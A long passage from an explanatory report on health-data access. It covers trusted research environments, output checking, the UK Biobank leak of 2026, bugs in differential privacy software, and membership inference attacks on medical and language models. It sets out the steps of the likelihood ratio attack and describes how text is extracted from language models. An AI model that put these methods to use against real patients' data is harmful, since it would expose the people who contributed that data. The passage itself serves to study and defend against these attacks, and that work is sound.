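The heart-failure model shows how the five questions work in practice. To train it, a university researcher first applies to the hospital, explaining what she hopes to find out, who might benefit, and which parts of the records she needs. A panel then decides whether the project is acceptable. At Our Future Health, a British programme that collects volunteers' health data, an independent board approves only research that is in the public good. According to Our Future Health's *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe*, staff also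 review the researcher, her organisation and the country each is based in.

She should also state in her application that she wants to take a trained model out at the end, so that the panel can consider the risk before she spends a year on the work. Reel, Cole and Jefferson recommend this on behalf of GRAIMATTER, a British project on releasing such models.

Next she takes a course on handling confidential data, often with a test, and learns how to prepare results that staff can release quickly. She and her university then sign a contract, and breaking it can bring serious penalties. Genomics England's *Data security and you* tells users of its national genome collection that one deliberate breach can get their whole institution banned. An attempt to identify a participant can lead to a criminal charge or a heavy fine. The risk of a ban presumably gives a researcher's colleagues a reason to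 watch what she does too.

Meanwhile, the hospital's staff prepare a de-identified dataset with only the fields that the panel approved. The researcher logs in from her own office and sees an ordinary desktop with the usual statistical software, but it runs on a computer in the hospital's facility, and the files stay there. Some facilities record what users do. The ONS, for example, logs keystrokes and mouse movements, which staff can review if they have a concern.

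Inside the environment, a researcher can try different kinds of models and work with approved colleagues. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues point out in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* that restrictions apply only when a model is about to leave the environment.

When she has something to publish, she puts the file in the airlock, a holding area she can't take files out of herself. Staff inspect the file and release it, ask for changes or refuse. In some environments the researcher checks first. OpenSAFELY's *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server* describes researchers applying disclosure controls to their own results before a team of trained checkers looks at them. Once the hospital releases the file, she can publish it in a journal or post it online, and the hospital no longer controls who reads it.

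### Four arrangements that people confuse

People use "controlled access" for at least four arrangements, and these protect contributors to very different degrees.

In the oldest form of controlled access, the hospital approves a researcher and sends her a copy of the data under contract. The terms may be strict, but the hospital can't see whether she follows them. Some NHS analysts have admitted to moving patients' records onto unofficial laptops without anyone noticing. They meant no harm and did it because the approved computers lacked the software they wanted.

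In the second, researchers log in to a cloud platform, but nobody inspects the files they take out. This looks like a trusted research environment from outside, and the contract may forbid exports. UK Biobank moved from downloads to a platform in 2024. BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* reports that researchers were told to analyse the data there without exporting it, but someone exported participants' records, which sellers then offered online in April 2026. UK Biobank's compliance system had relied more on contracts than on technical controls, according to *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* from HDR UK, Britain's national institute for health data science.

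A trusted research environment adds a check on outputs. Researchers can still read individual records, memorise a fact or photograph the screen, but they can't take out half a million records without getting a file past a checker.

In the fourth arrangement, researchers have no direct access to the records. They send code to the data holder, who runs it and returns only the results. OpenSAFELY, a system for analysing NHS patients' records in England, gives researchers randomly generated dummy data for writing and testing their programs, which then run on the real records. NHS England decides which projects may use the system, and staff check the results before release.

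SafeInsights, a research hub for education data in the United States, takes the same approach. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2026) explains that an organisation such as an online mathematics platform reviews a researcher's code, runs it on its own students' data and reviews the results before returning them. SafeInsights is still under development, so Zhang and colleagues tested the workflow on a public dataset of 390,509 answers from 4,743 students. They trained four kinds of model to predict whether a student would get a problem right, and designed the code to return only measures of how well each model predicted. In a real run, no student's record would have to leave the platform.

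This last arrangement protects contributors from a curious researcher and keeps calculations exact, but it gives up part of the case for exact data, since the researcher with three puzzling patients couldn't open their records to see what had gone wrong. Ritchie and colleagues also point out that a researcher who can only send code might be tempted to hide a patient's record inside a set of results, while someone who can already see the data would gain little from doing so. They think the risk is small in practice because the tricks required have no real statistical use and stand out when anyone reads the code.

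About 100 secure environments for health data now operate in the UK. According to HDR UK, most limit what researchers can take out, but others may be more permissive, and there are no mandatory standards. So a contributor who is told that their data are in a secure environment can't tell from that alone whether anyone checks what researchers take out.

The British government has backed controlled access for human genetic data, at least for the organisations it funds. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published on 2 July, is meant to clarify what is expected of government-funded organisations that hold such data. It covers how they should decide whom to admit, how approved users should reach the data, which existing rules on computer and staff security apply, and what to consider when an application comes from abroad. The Health Research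 Authority, which regulates health research, lists the main expectations in *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) as secure data environments (another name for trusted research environments), controls on international access, and security measures based on the Five Safes.

### How staff check a table

Suppose the researcher wants to publish this table of patients who take a certain drug.

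| Age | No heart failure | Heart failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 46 | 1 | 47 |
| 40 to 64 | 310 | 38 | 348 |
| 65 and over | 512 | 121 | 633 |
| All ages | 868 | 160 | 1,028 |

One patient under 40 has heart failure. A colleague who knows that a 35-year-old man takes the drug and was in hospital for a heart problem may realise that the man is that patient. If the table also split patients by alcohol use, the colleague could learn something new about him. Environments therefore set a minimum count. If the hospital's minimum is 10, the checker sends the table back.

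Blanking out the 1 isn't enough, because anyone can recover it by subtracting 46 from 47, or 38 and 121 from 160. The researcher could blank out more cells until the subtraction no longer works, but merging the first two rows is simpler. The new row, for everyone under 65, reads 356, 39 and 395, and every count in the table is now well above 10.

The checker also needs to know what the environment has released before. If another researcher has already published the row for ages 40 to 64, a reader can subtract it from the merged row and get back 46, 1 and 47. Statisticians call this differencing. It can happen with two ordinary tables that different people requested months apart.

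Large counts can also reveal information about individuals. If a table shows that all 60 patients in some group tested positive for a drug, anyone who knows that a person belongs to the group knows that person's result. Ritchie and colleagues call this class disclosure and say that how much it matters depends heavily on context. For example, a checker might release a table showing that all 60 patients in a heart clinic had a heart scan.

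Checkers don't have to examine every result this closely, because they divide statistics into "safe" and "unsafe" types. Percentiles, survival curves and tables of counts are unsafe, so a checker looks at each one. Regression coefficients are normally safe, because each depends on all the patients and adding one more patient changes them all slightly. The exception is a regression that is equivalent to a table. If the researcher predicts blood pressure from a single yes-or-no fact that is true of only one patient, the constant and the coefficient add up to exactly that patient's blood pressure. Checkers can spot such a regression easily because it has only one or two variables.

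### Why the rules don't fit model weights

A trained neural network resembles a regression in that its weights summarise all the patients, and retraining it with one more patient would change every weight. Ritchie and colleagues take this comparison seriously but explain where it fails.

A large regression might have a hundred coefficients, while a neural network may have millions of weights, usually stored in a file that people can't read. The checker can't apply a minimum count to these weights, because they aren't counts of people. Support vector machines, a common type of classifier, store some of their training examples in the file, as nearest-neighbour models do. Ritchie and colleagues show a saved file for a simple linear regression that includes all four observations used to fit it.

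Even if a checker found something in the file, it still wouldn't be clear what should count as a disclosure. The traditional rules deal with one fact about one person, such as a count of 1 in a table. They don't cover a model from which someone could rebuild a blurred version of a patient's scan. The doctors who treated an unusual tumour might recognise it in a blurred scan, even if the scan meant nothing to most people. Ritchie and colleagues admit that disclosure is poorly defined even for ordinary statistics, where checkers rely on recognising it by eye. They can't do this with a neural network. Reel and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their experiments, and want staff to run simulated attacks on a model before releasing it.

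### When averages gave people away

Geneticists had already found that a minimum count isn't always enough. Many diseases have small links to common genetic variants, and researchers find these links by comparing how often each variant occurs in patients and in healthy people. For years they freely published these frequencies for hundreds of thousands of variants at a time. Each figure covered perhaps a thousand people, so it seemed unable to reveal anything about one of them.

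In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that it could. They were working on a forensic problem, how to tell whether a suspect's DNA is present in a sample that mixes DNA from many people. The same method works on published averages if the attacker already has the person's genetic data and knows how common each variant is in the general population. For every variant, the attacker compares two distances:

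D = |person − population| − |person − study group|

Here "person" is the share of her two copies that carry the variant (0, ½ or 1), and the other two terms are the average shares in the study group and the population. D is positive when her share is closer to the study group's average than to the population's.

A single variant reveals almost nothing about whether someone is in the group. If 30% of copies in the population carry it, adding a woman with two copies to a group of 1,000 raises the group's expected average from 30% to about 30.07%. Chance alone moves the average of a group that size by about one percentage point. But if she is in the group, her data shift every average slightly towards her own values, while chance shifts the averages in both directions and largely cancels out. Over tens of thousands of variants, the small shifts add up, and the average of D becomes clearly positive.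 If everyone in the group has the same disease, the attacker then knows that she has it too.

This was a membership inference attack, years before researchers used the term for machine learning. It also illustrates why people worry about model weights, which are likewise a very large set of exact numbers computed from the same contributors' data.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the main American database of such studies, responded within weeks. It took the averages off its public website and made researchers apply for them, as they already had to for individual records. It chose to keep the figures exact and restrict who could see them, rather than publish fewer averages or add noise to them.

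Ten years later NIH reversed most of this. Since November 2018 it has let anyone see the averages from most studies without applying. It still restricts averages from studies that the responsible institutions have marked as sensitive, for example because they deal with a stigmatised condition or a small, isolated population. The attack was still possible, but NIH weighed the benefit of open averages against the risk to participants and concluded that most faced little danger, because an attacker would already need to have their genetic data.

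### Judgement against a worst-case limit

Supporters of differential privacy can draw the opposite lesson from this history. Before 2008, competent people wrongly judged the averages to be safe. Controlled access sets no limit on what an approved output reveals. Checkers look for problems they know about, mostly one file at a time. An organisation using differential privacy has to add up the total leak as it releases more results from the same patients, but nobody does this in a controlled-access environment.

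Ritchie replies that this is the wrong standard. He complains that academic work on data access concentrates on hypothetical risks and worst cases, with little attention to evidence about actual breaches or to the drawbacks of protection. In his view, an institution that thinks this way protects itself to the public's detriment. He favours starting from the assumption that the data should be available, treating confidentiality as a constraint on how to provide them, and basing decisions on what researchers have actually done. He also accepts that no option has zero risk and that every estimate of risk is partly subjective.

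The definition of differential privacy assumes a worst case, an attacker who knows every record but one. On this view, that attacker is so unlike anyone a hospital will deal with that the worst case is a poor guide to how much accuracy to sacrifice. The hospital knows who an approved researcher is and who employs her. She has a career to lose, and the hospital can see what she did and punish her for it. The hospital should also count the harm from research that doesn't happen. Desai and colleagues note that public bodies rarely do so, although people can die because a treatment was never discovered, just as someone can lose a job because of a leak.

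I find that a reasonable answer for the people inside the environment.

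## Who must be trusted, and how each protection has failed

An approved researcher could lose her career for misusing patients' records, but that risk doesn't deter someone else who logs in with her password. Patients also depend on other people when a hospital shares their records. The table shows whom they have to trust under four arrangements.

| | Contractual download | Trusted research environment | Central differential privacy | Local differential privacy |
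|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data holder | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it receives only noisy data |
| Holder's staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Researcher | Yes, she keeps a copy | Partly, she sees records but can't take files out unchecked | No, if she sees only noisy results | No |
| Platform supplier | No, but the researcher's own IT department, yes | Yes | Yes, if it stores the exact data | No |
| Author of the privacy code | No | Only if software checks the outputs | Yes | Yes |
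| Recipient of the output | Yes, if the researcher's own checks miss something | Yes, if the staff's checks miss something | No, within the limit ε sets | No, within the limit ε sets |

With central differential privacy, patients still have to trust the hospital, its staff and any cloud company that stores the exact records for it, though secure hardware enclaves can reduce the risk from the cloud company. They no longer have to trust the people who receive the finished model. This includes the researcher, provided she doesn't handle the records herself. Whoever cleans the records and debugs the training code will usually see them, so a hospital that lets a researcher run DP-SGD herself still has to vet her.

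With local differential privacy, patients don't have to trust the hospital, its staff or its supplier, because exact answers never leave their phones. They still have to trust whoever wrote the code that adds the noise, and that person often works for the organisation that wants the answers. A patient can't tell from one noisy answer whether the phone added enough noise.

### The UK Biobank incident of April 2026

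On 14 April 2026 a researcher who was probably in China, and who asked to stay anonymous, emailed UK Biobank to say that its participants' data were for sale on Xianyu, an Alibaba-owned website where people sell things to each other. UK Biobank's board set up an Oversight Committee to investigate, whose report UK Biobank (2026) published in June. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary results that anyone could download free. Three seemed to offer individual participants' records, without their names.

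The first listing advertised tables covering all 500,000 participants, including their coded diagnoses. UK Biobank posed as a buyer, obtained screenshots from the seller and matched them to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export the data, then offered them for sale. Another listing led to Tongji Hospital, where the lead researcher said a temporary employee had done much the same through another registered researcher's account.

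In the remaining case, a screenshot in the listing showed identifiers that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. But the lead researcher there examined the seller's dataset and found that it wasn't the one the project had received. UK Biobank traced it to a different project at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. The committee had no clear explanation for the screenshot. It also warns that its whole account relies heavily on what the institutions said, which it had little opportunity to verify.

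From 2024, nearly all approved researchers had to work on UK Biobank's cloud platform, which stopped them from downloading the files that UK Biobank supplied. They could still download files they had made themselves, because they needed their results for publication. UK Biobank believes that the people behind the listings modified the supplied data and then exported them as if they were results. The platform did not inspect the contents of files before they were exported. Researchers were forbidden to export participants' records, and a training course explained this rule.

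UK Biobank knew about this gap. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it had an output check, but researchers continued to use everything else without one. UK Biobank chose to develop an automated system, which was not due until 2027, mainly because it estimated that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff.

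UK Biobank also failed to notice the exports. The company that runs the platform checked for unusual downloads after they had happened, and another contractor searched the internet and the dark web for UK Biobank data. Neither raised an alarm about the listings. An independent risk expert who advised UK Biobank's committee concluded that without the anonymous email, UK Biobank might never have found out. Each institution also had to verify once a year that everyone with access was properly registered, but this had not helped either.

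Alibaba removed the listings with help from the British and Chinese governments, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. It's hard to be sure of that, because at least one seller was able and willing to supply real records. UK Biobank's contractor got a sample of them from the Tongji listing.

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) announced a phased reopening from September. Researchers would at first be unable to download any results, then staff would check a limited number by hand, and automated checks would follow by early 2027. The reopening took longer than he hoped. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that by 22 October an outside security firm had confirmed that the platform met security requirements, but UK Biobank was still waiting for official approval.

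### Copies outside the platform

Downloaded copies of the data were probably a larger exposure than the listings. Between 2012 and 2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects received copies of participants' data to keep on their own computers. UK Biobank's committee counts about 1,500 institutions that could download data under those rules, and about 700 whose contracts have ended but that have not confirmed deleting the data. About 200 more have exemptions from the 2024 ban on downloads. In March, medConfidential, a group that campaigns for medical privacy, had complained in *Annex 4* (2026) that it was unclear which projects were exempt. The committee adds that some institutions may have taken records off the platform in breach of the ban, but gives no number.

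An output check has no effect on copies that have already left UK Biobank's control. UK Biobank can ask an institution to confirm that it has deleted the data, and its contract allows it to audit the answer. It has also made deletion a condition of returning to the platform, as Collins told researchers. That gives an institution a strong reason to comply only if it still wants to use the data. Even an honest confirmation may be wrong if somebody left a copy on an old laptop or in a backup.

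Some copies are public because researchers accidentally posted data along with their code, which scientific journals commonly require them to publish. The data went mostly to GitHub, a website for sharing code. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026) describes one such dataset, which had millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants. That is close to the number in the first Xianyu listing, and this dataset was free. Deleting the file from GitHub doesn't delete the copies that other people have made.

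medConfidential (2026) criticises UK Biobank's report for not telling participants that "it has all leaked". "All" goes further than the evidence, because UK Biobank never let researchers download participants' whole genome sequences, and the listings that its staff traced contained tables of other data. But the claim is close to true for hospital diagnoses, given the file on GitHub.

The consequences for participants depend on whether anyone can put names to the records. UK Biobank's committee knows of no participant in 14 years who was identified without their own help, and expresses this as a rate of less than 1 in 500,000. But this figure covers only cases that UK Biobank heard about. Someone who recognised a colleague's record would have no reason to report it, and UK Biobank had failed to notice the sale of its data on a public website. The committee accepts that a determined person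 could identify someone by combining the data with other sources.

The committee also thinks that existing research on the risk lacks "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour". Rocher and Morley (2026), in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, reply in effect that the science is already clear, and that people in such data are often vulnerable to re-identification. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because there is good evidence that detailed medical histories are distinctive enough to identify people, but very little evidence about how often anyone tries to do so.

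In the eighth of its nine recommendations, the committee says UK Biobank and similar organisations should commission outside research into this risk and ways to reduce it. The possible measures it names are differential privacy, generalisation (giving less detail), randomisation, and homomorphic encryption, which lets people calculate with data that stay encrypted. The research should take account of new AI models, and the committee separately warns that people might extract records from a model's weights. The committee recommends studying differential privacy but has not recommended using it. Its more urgent recommendations are an output check, the deletion of old copies, a review of how researchers get access, and a security team that looks for leaked data.

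### Did controlled access fail?

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues from the incident that reviewing people before they get access has limits. A panel can approve a sensible project at a reputable hospital without knowing who will be using the data two years later. Inoue wants to keep the initial review, but also to continue oversight after approval and make institutions answerable for what happens to the data. *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science*, published in *Nature*, is more pessimistic. It supports keeping data in one place for researchers to analyse remotely, but points out that an authorised user can still misuse the data. It proposes an international agreement that combines real-time auditing with legal penalties.

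People who run secure environments answer that UK Biobank's platform was never a proper one. *Trust without safeguards*, a May 2026 article in *The BMJ*, argues that researchers are not experts in disclosure risk, so a mature service has somebody else inspect their results before release. On this view, UK Biobank was an outlier that left confidentiality to individual researchers. PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean for the Health Data Research Service* similarly blames the practice of removing names and handing out copies that nobody can then control.

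UK Biobank's own timetable supports this. It expected the platform to be ready for NHS England to assess as a secure data environment only by the end of 2027. A year before the incident, the health service had also refused to let family doctors' records onto the platform without an output check, so the missing airlock was a known concern before the defenders cited it.

Still, UK Biobank said it followed the Five Safes. It described "safe settings" as a contract with strict security requirements, and "safe outputs" as staff review of researchers' publications. Reviewing a finished paper can't prevent a file from leaving the platform months earlier. Because the Five Safes are questions rather than minimum standards, an institution can answer all five without having an airlock. And if people dismiss every environment that fails as not a real one, no incident can count against controlled access.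 HDR UK calls for independent oversight and accreditation, which would at least establish in advance which environments meet the standard.

An airlock would probably have stopped these exports. A checker who opened the file would have seen a row for every participant, which no legitimate table of results needs. But in the automated version, AI software will decide which files a person needs to look at, and someone who has already passed off records as results may find a way to fool the software too. UK Biobank's committee is therefore too confident when it says that the incident "should no longer be possible" once there is an output check. An airlock also doesn't stop an unregistered person from using a borrowed account to read records on the screen.

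Differential privacy would have helped only if UK Biobank had used it in place of access to records. Adding noise to the published results would not have prevented the listings, because the people behind them took the data used in the analysis. If researchers had only been able to submit questions and receive noisy answers, they would have had no exact records to export. But questions from UK Biobank's more than 28,000 researchers would all have used up the same participants' privacy budget. UK Biobank would also still have held the original records.

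Some scientists worry about overreacting. One, whose comments the Science Media Centre published, thinks the committee struck the right balance and that treating every researcher as a risk would stifle research. This is a fair warning about vetting and surveillance but a weak argument against an output check, which applies to files and doesn't require suspecting the people who made them.

### Mistakes in differential privacy software

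No publicly known failure of differential privacy compares with the appearance of half a million people's diagnoses on a shopping site. But the guarantee applies to the mathematical method, and the software that hospitals run may not implement that method correctly. Such software has had flaws several times, even in the simplest method, which adds Laplace noise to a count.

Ilya Mironov described the problem in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits for Differential Privacy* (2012). The proof assumes that noise can take any value, but a computer can store only certain numbers, so its noise has gaps. Imagine a very crude computer that makes noise at ε = 1 by picking a number u from 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, calculating −ln(u), and choosing a plus or minus sign at random. If the true count is 20 and the computer picks u = 0.5 and a plus sign, the hospital publishes 20.6931. If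 the count had been 19, publishing that number would have required noise of 1.6931, but the nearest values this computer can produce are 1.6928 and 1.6983. So anyone who sees 20.6931 can rule out 19 and knows that the patient in question is in the data.

Real computers use a far finer grid, with gaps in the last few digits, but an attacker can use those gaps in the same way. If a result is possible with a patient's data and impossible without it, the pure guarantee fails at every ε. Mironov found that all four general-purpose systems then publicly available were vulnerable, and that an attacker needed only a few questions.

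He repaired this by keeping results within a fixed range and rounding them to steps about as large as the noise. On the crude computer, 20.6931 and 20.6928 would both become 21, removing the telltale digits. Other developers avoid fractions by drawing whole-number noise, as the US Census Bureau did for the 2020 census.

Jin, McMurtry and colleagues carried out a similar attack on Gaussian noise, including on neural networks trained with DP-SGD, in *Are We There Yet?* (2022). They also found a new leak in the whole-number methods. The time a computer takes to draw the noise can depend on how large the noise is, so someone who can time it precisely may be able to remove some of the protection. Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues reported another mistake in essentially all the software libraries in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries and How to Fix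 It* (2022). When a computer adds up a long list of numbers, it rounds as it goes, and one extra record can change the rounding of everything after it. One person's record can then change the total by more than the proof allows, so the library adds too little noise. Casacuberta and colleagues proposed fixes, such as different ways of adding up the numbers.

Apple's early use of local differential privacy failed in a different way, because the code did what Apple intended. Apple announced in 2016 that it would collect some data from its customers' devices this way, but didn't publish its epsilons. Tang, Korolova and colleagues found them by taking apart Apple's Mac software, and reported them in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017). Each item a computer sent had a seemingly strict ε of 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total of up to 16 a day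 across four uses, including emojis and new words. Because this allowance reset every day, the total could reach 480 after 30 days, which is too high for the formula to give any meaningful guarantee.

These were maximums, and many people would have sent less. Apple also says it removes identifiers from the data it receives, which makes it harder to add up one person's contributions. But relying on this means trusting Apple to do it, and the local model was meant to make that trust unnecessary. Apple later disclosed its epsilons and daily limits for several uses, but a daily limit still doesn't cap the total privacy loss over time.

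A third kind of failure is an ordinary programming error. In one case, published code for training an image classifier was supposed to guarantee ε = 0.21 but added too little noise. To test the code, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022, *Debugging Differential Privacy*) trained many thousands of models, some with a particular image in the training data and some without it, and measured how well an attacker could tell the two groups apart. If ε had been 0.21, an attack with a 1% false positive rate could have succeeded at most about 1.2% of the time. Their attack succeeded so much more often that ε had to be at least 2.79.

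An audit like this can disprove a privacy guarantee but cannot prove one. It also used to require a great deal of computation. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) greatly reduced that requirement in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* by planting many test examples in a single model at once. A hospital could now reasonably audit its own heart-failure model this way before publishing it.

The last mistake was common practice for years. DP-SGD's accounting relies on drawing each batch at random, but this produces batches of varying sizes, which are awkward for training hardware. Many developers instead shuffled the records, split them into equal batches, and still reported the ε for random draws. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the true ε can be substantially higher.

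Each batch for the hospital's model contains 1% of patients, so a full pass through the data takes 100 batches. If the batches are drawn at random, a given patient has about a 37% chance of not appearing in any of them, and an attacker can't tell whether her record was used in that pass. If the records are shuffled instead, she appears exactly once in every pass, but the privacy accounting still counts the uncertainty that random draws would have provided.

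Developers can fix this by drawing batches the way the proof assumes. Opacus, a widely used DP-SGD library from Meta, does so by default, and Chua and colleagues have since shown how to do it for large models. A developer who prefers shuffling can keep it but has to use privacy accounting that fits shuffling. The ε reported for models trained before the discrepancy was understood may still be too low.

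### Finding a failure and undoing it

Stolen records are easy to recognise once someone sees them. UK Biobank's analysts needed only a screenshot to work out which project the first batch came from. A failed guarantee doesn't show in the same way. A model trained with too little noise looks normal, and may even be a little more accurate, so its developers have a reason to be pleased with it. (The code that Tramèr and colleagues audited had attracted attention partly because its results were so good for such a small ε.)

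On the other hand, outsiders can look for errors in differential privacy software before anyone is harmed. If the code is public, they don't need permission or access to patients' data. Apple's software was not public, but the researchers still managed to check it for errors. Nobody outside UK Biobank could have tested its airlock in this way, although people who used the platform could presumably see that their files left without inspection. Only UK Biobank and its supplier could monitor whether anyone was exporting records, and they needed a tip from a stranger to find out.

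The two kinds of failure also expose people differently. Someone with a borrowed password could take the diagnoses of everyone in UK Biobank and sell the full table to each buyer. A mistake in differential privacy software can affect even more people, because it weakens the protection of everyone in every dataset the software is used on. But an attacker still has to exploit the mistake, usually against one person at a time, and may learn only that the person was in the data. The floating-point attack is worse because it can give the attacker certainty, but only if they can see every digit of the results.

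Neither failure can be fully reversed. UK Biobank reports that it has banned institutions and demanded deletion, and that 158 participants had confirmed by 22 May that they wanted to withdraw. Withdrawing can stop future use of a person's data on the platform, but it can't delete a copy on somebody's hard drive in another country. If the hospital finds a bug in its DP-SGD code, it can fix the code and train a new model, but the old weights are still on other people's computers. Publishing a noisier replacement doesn't undo what the first model revealed, and it uses up more of the patients' privacy budget.

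If the hospital kept a record of how it drew its batches and how much noise it added, it can often work out how bad the mistake was by calculating the correct ε. It can then tell its patients that ε was, say, 4 rather than the 1 it had reported. UK Biobank can't make a comparable calculation because it doesn't know how many copies of its data exist or who has them.

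## How much a trained model reveals about its contributors

A hospital that keeps its records in a trusted research environment still has to decide which trained models may leave it. If a model trained on exact data reveals nothing about individuals, staff can release it like any other result, and adding noise would make it less accurate for no benefit. If it reveals a lot, publishing its weights effectively publishes the records, so the model needs the same protection. Researchers try to find out how much a model reveals by attacking it, and the results vary enormously, even between patients in the same dataset.

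Some models, including nearest-neighbour models and support vector machines, can be judged unsafe without a test because their files contain training examples. A decision tree, which sorts patients into ever smaller groups, comes close to storing a training example if one of its final groups contains only one person. For neural networks and most other models, someone has to run an attack to find out how much the model reveals.

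### How a modern attack works

Researchers mostly test for membership inference, which means determining whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. This is a less ambitious goal than extraction, which means recovering the record itself, because anyone who extracts a record from a model also learns that it was in the training data.

Early attackers often just checked how confident a model was about a record. This works badly because some patients are easy to predict. Any sensible model gives a healthy 25-year-old a low risk of heart failure, whether or not his record was in the training data. The likelihood ratio attack, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, corrects for this. Suppose an attacker has the record of a woman called Anna and wants to know whether the hospital used it. The attacker would:

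1. Gather data similar to the hospital's and train a hundred or more comparison models on random parts of it, with Anna's record in half of them.
2. Run her record through every comparison model and note the probability p that each gives to the correct answer, which is what really happened to her.
3. Convert each p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because these roughly follow a bell curve. Fit one curve to the models trained with Anna and another to the models trained without her.
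4. Run her record through the hospital's model once and see which curve fits the result better. If the "with Anna" curve is higher at that point by a large enough factor, conclude that she was a contributor.

The attack works well if the two curves are far apart. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, use this to calculate a score for each person:

AUC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²))

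Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds for models trained with her record, and m₀ and s₀ are the corresponding values for models trained without it. Φ is the bell-curve probability used earlier to define μ. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model trained on her record is more confident about her than a model trained without it. An AUC of 0.5 means the attacker can only guess, and an AUC of 1 means the attack always works.

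Suppose the models typically give the correct answer about Anna a probability of 40% without her record and 90% with it. In log-odds, these are −0.4 and 2.2. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, her AUC is 0.97. For a man whose record raises the probability of the correct answer about him only from 80% to 81%, the AUC is 0.52. Anna is exposed because her case is unusual, so the models can learn to predict it only from her own record.

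An average over all patients can hide people like Anna. If 20 of the hospital's 20,000 patients are as exposed as she is, and an attacker can only guess about the others, the average AUC is 0.5005. Researchers therefore also report how many contributors an attack finds when its false positive rate is very low, meaning it hardly ever flags anyone by mistake.

Low false positive rates also matter because contributors are usually a small minority. Suppose again that the 20,000 patients live in a region of a million people. An attack with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly flag 98 people. If it correctly flagged only 1% of the contributors, or 200 people, two-thirds of those flagged would be in the data, and an employer could act on that information.

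Training the comparison models takes a lot of computing power. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) calls this the main obstacle to using such attacks in routine, large-scale audits. A 2024 version of the attack needs only one or two comparison models, because it also compares the model's answer about Anna with its answers about other people.

### Language models

Training comparison models for large language models took so much computation that most researchers used attacks without them, which often did no better than guessing. It was unclear whether the models were safe or the attacks were weak. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models on web text, the largest with about a billion weights. They then ran the likelihood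 ratio attack, using 128 comparison models in most experiments.

The full attack clearly beat guessing, so weak attacks were at least part of the explanation. But it didn't beat guessing by much on models trained in the usual way, with a single pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size. The highest AUC was just under 0.70, for a model with 85 million weights. For the largest model, it was 0.55.

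The risk rose when training repeated the same text. Hayes and colleagues trained one model for a single pass over a full dataset and another of the same kind for two passes over half of it, so that both processed the same amount of text. The AUC was 0.62 after one pass and 0.74 after two. Another model reached 0.80 after ten passes. This raises the risk for a hospital, which has far less text than the web and would probably train on it several times.

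Hayes and colleagues also checked whether they could extract the texts their attack had identified. Of the 1,000 texts it flagged most strongly, 713 were in the training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each text and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50 exactly. Even for the easiest of the 713 to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attacker may therefore be able to tell that a doctor's note was in the training data without being able to get the model to reproduce it.

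Other texts are much easier to extract. Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2021, and Knolle and colleagues cite a later attack that worked on commercial language models. Repetition matters here too. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (Nemecek, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which removing duplicates from the training data cut the amount of memorised text a model produced about tenfold. A hospital could do the same with notes that doctors copy from one visit to the next.

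The billion-weight model is small by current standards. When Hayes and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and made the model larger, the attack found more contributors. Their results for ordinary training may therefore understate the risk when a hospital further trains a large modern model on its own notes.

### Patients' scans and records

Knolle and colleagues measured the risk for individual patients in seven medical datasets of chest X-rays, mammograms, skin and eye images, heart tracings and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so each patient's data was used to train about 100 models. They calculated an AUC for each record and gave each patient the highest score among her records, because recognising one X-ray is enough to show that she was a contributor.

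The average results were close to guessing. But every dataset had a small group of highly vulnerable patients, some with scores close to 1. Knolle and colleagues had taken steps to prevent overfitting, so careless training doesn't explain this.

Larger models exposed many more people. On the skin images, no patient had a score of 0.95 or higher with the smallest model. With a larger model, 1 patient in 10,000 did, and with a much larger one that its developers had first trained on 14 million ordinary images, 1 in 10 did. That model was also much better at diagnosis, so a hospital that picked the most accurate model would have picked one that exposed many patients. Knolle and colleagues saw the same trend on chest X-rays, though the attacks were generally less successful there and the largest models weren't the most accurate.

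The risk was also uneven across groups. Patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common in the most exposed 1% of emergency records as in the whole dataset. Black patients were 31% more common and cancer patients 18% more common. Among mammograms, images with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common in the most exposed 1% as in the whole dataset, although the models had learned only to predict breast density. Small groups tended to be at greater risk, probably because a model has fewer similar patients to learn from and so relies more on each one.

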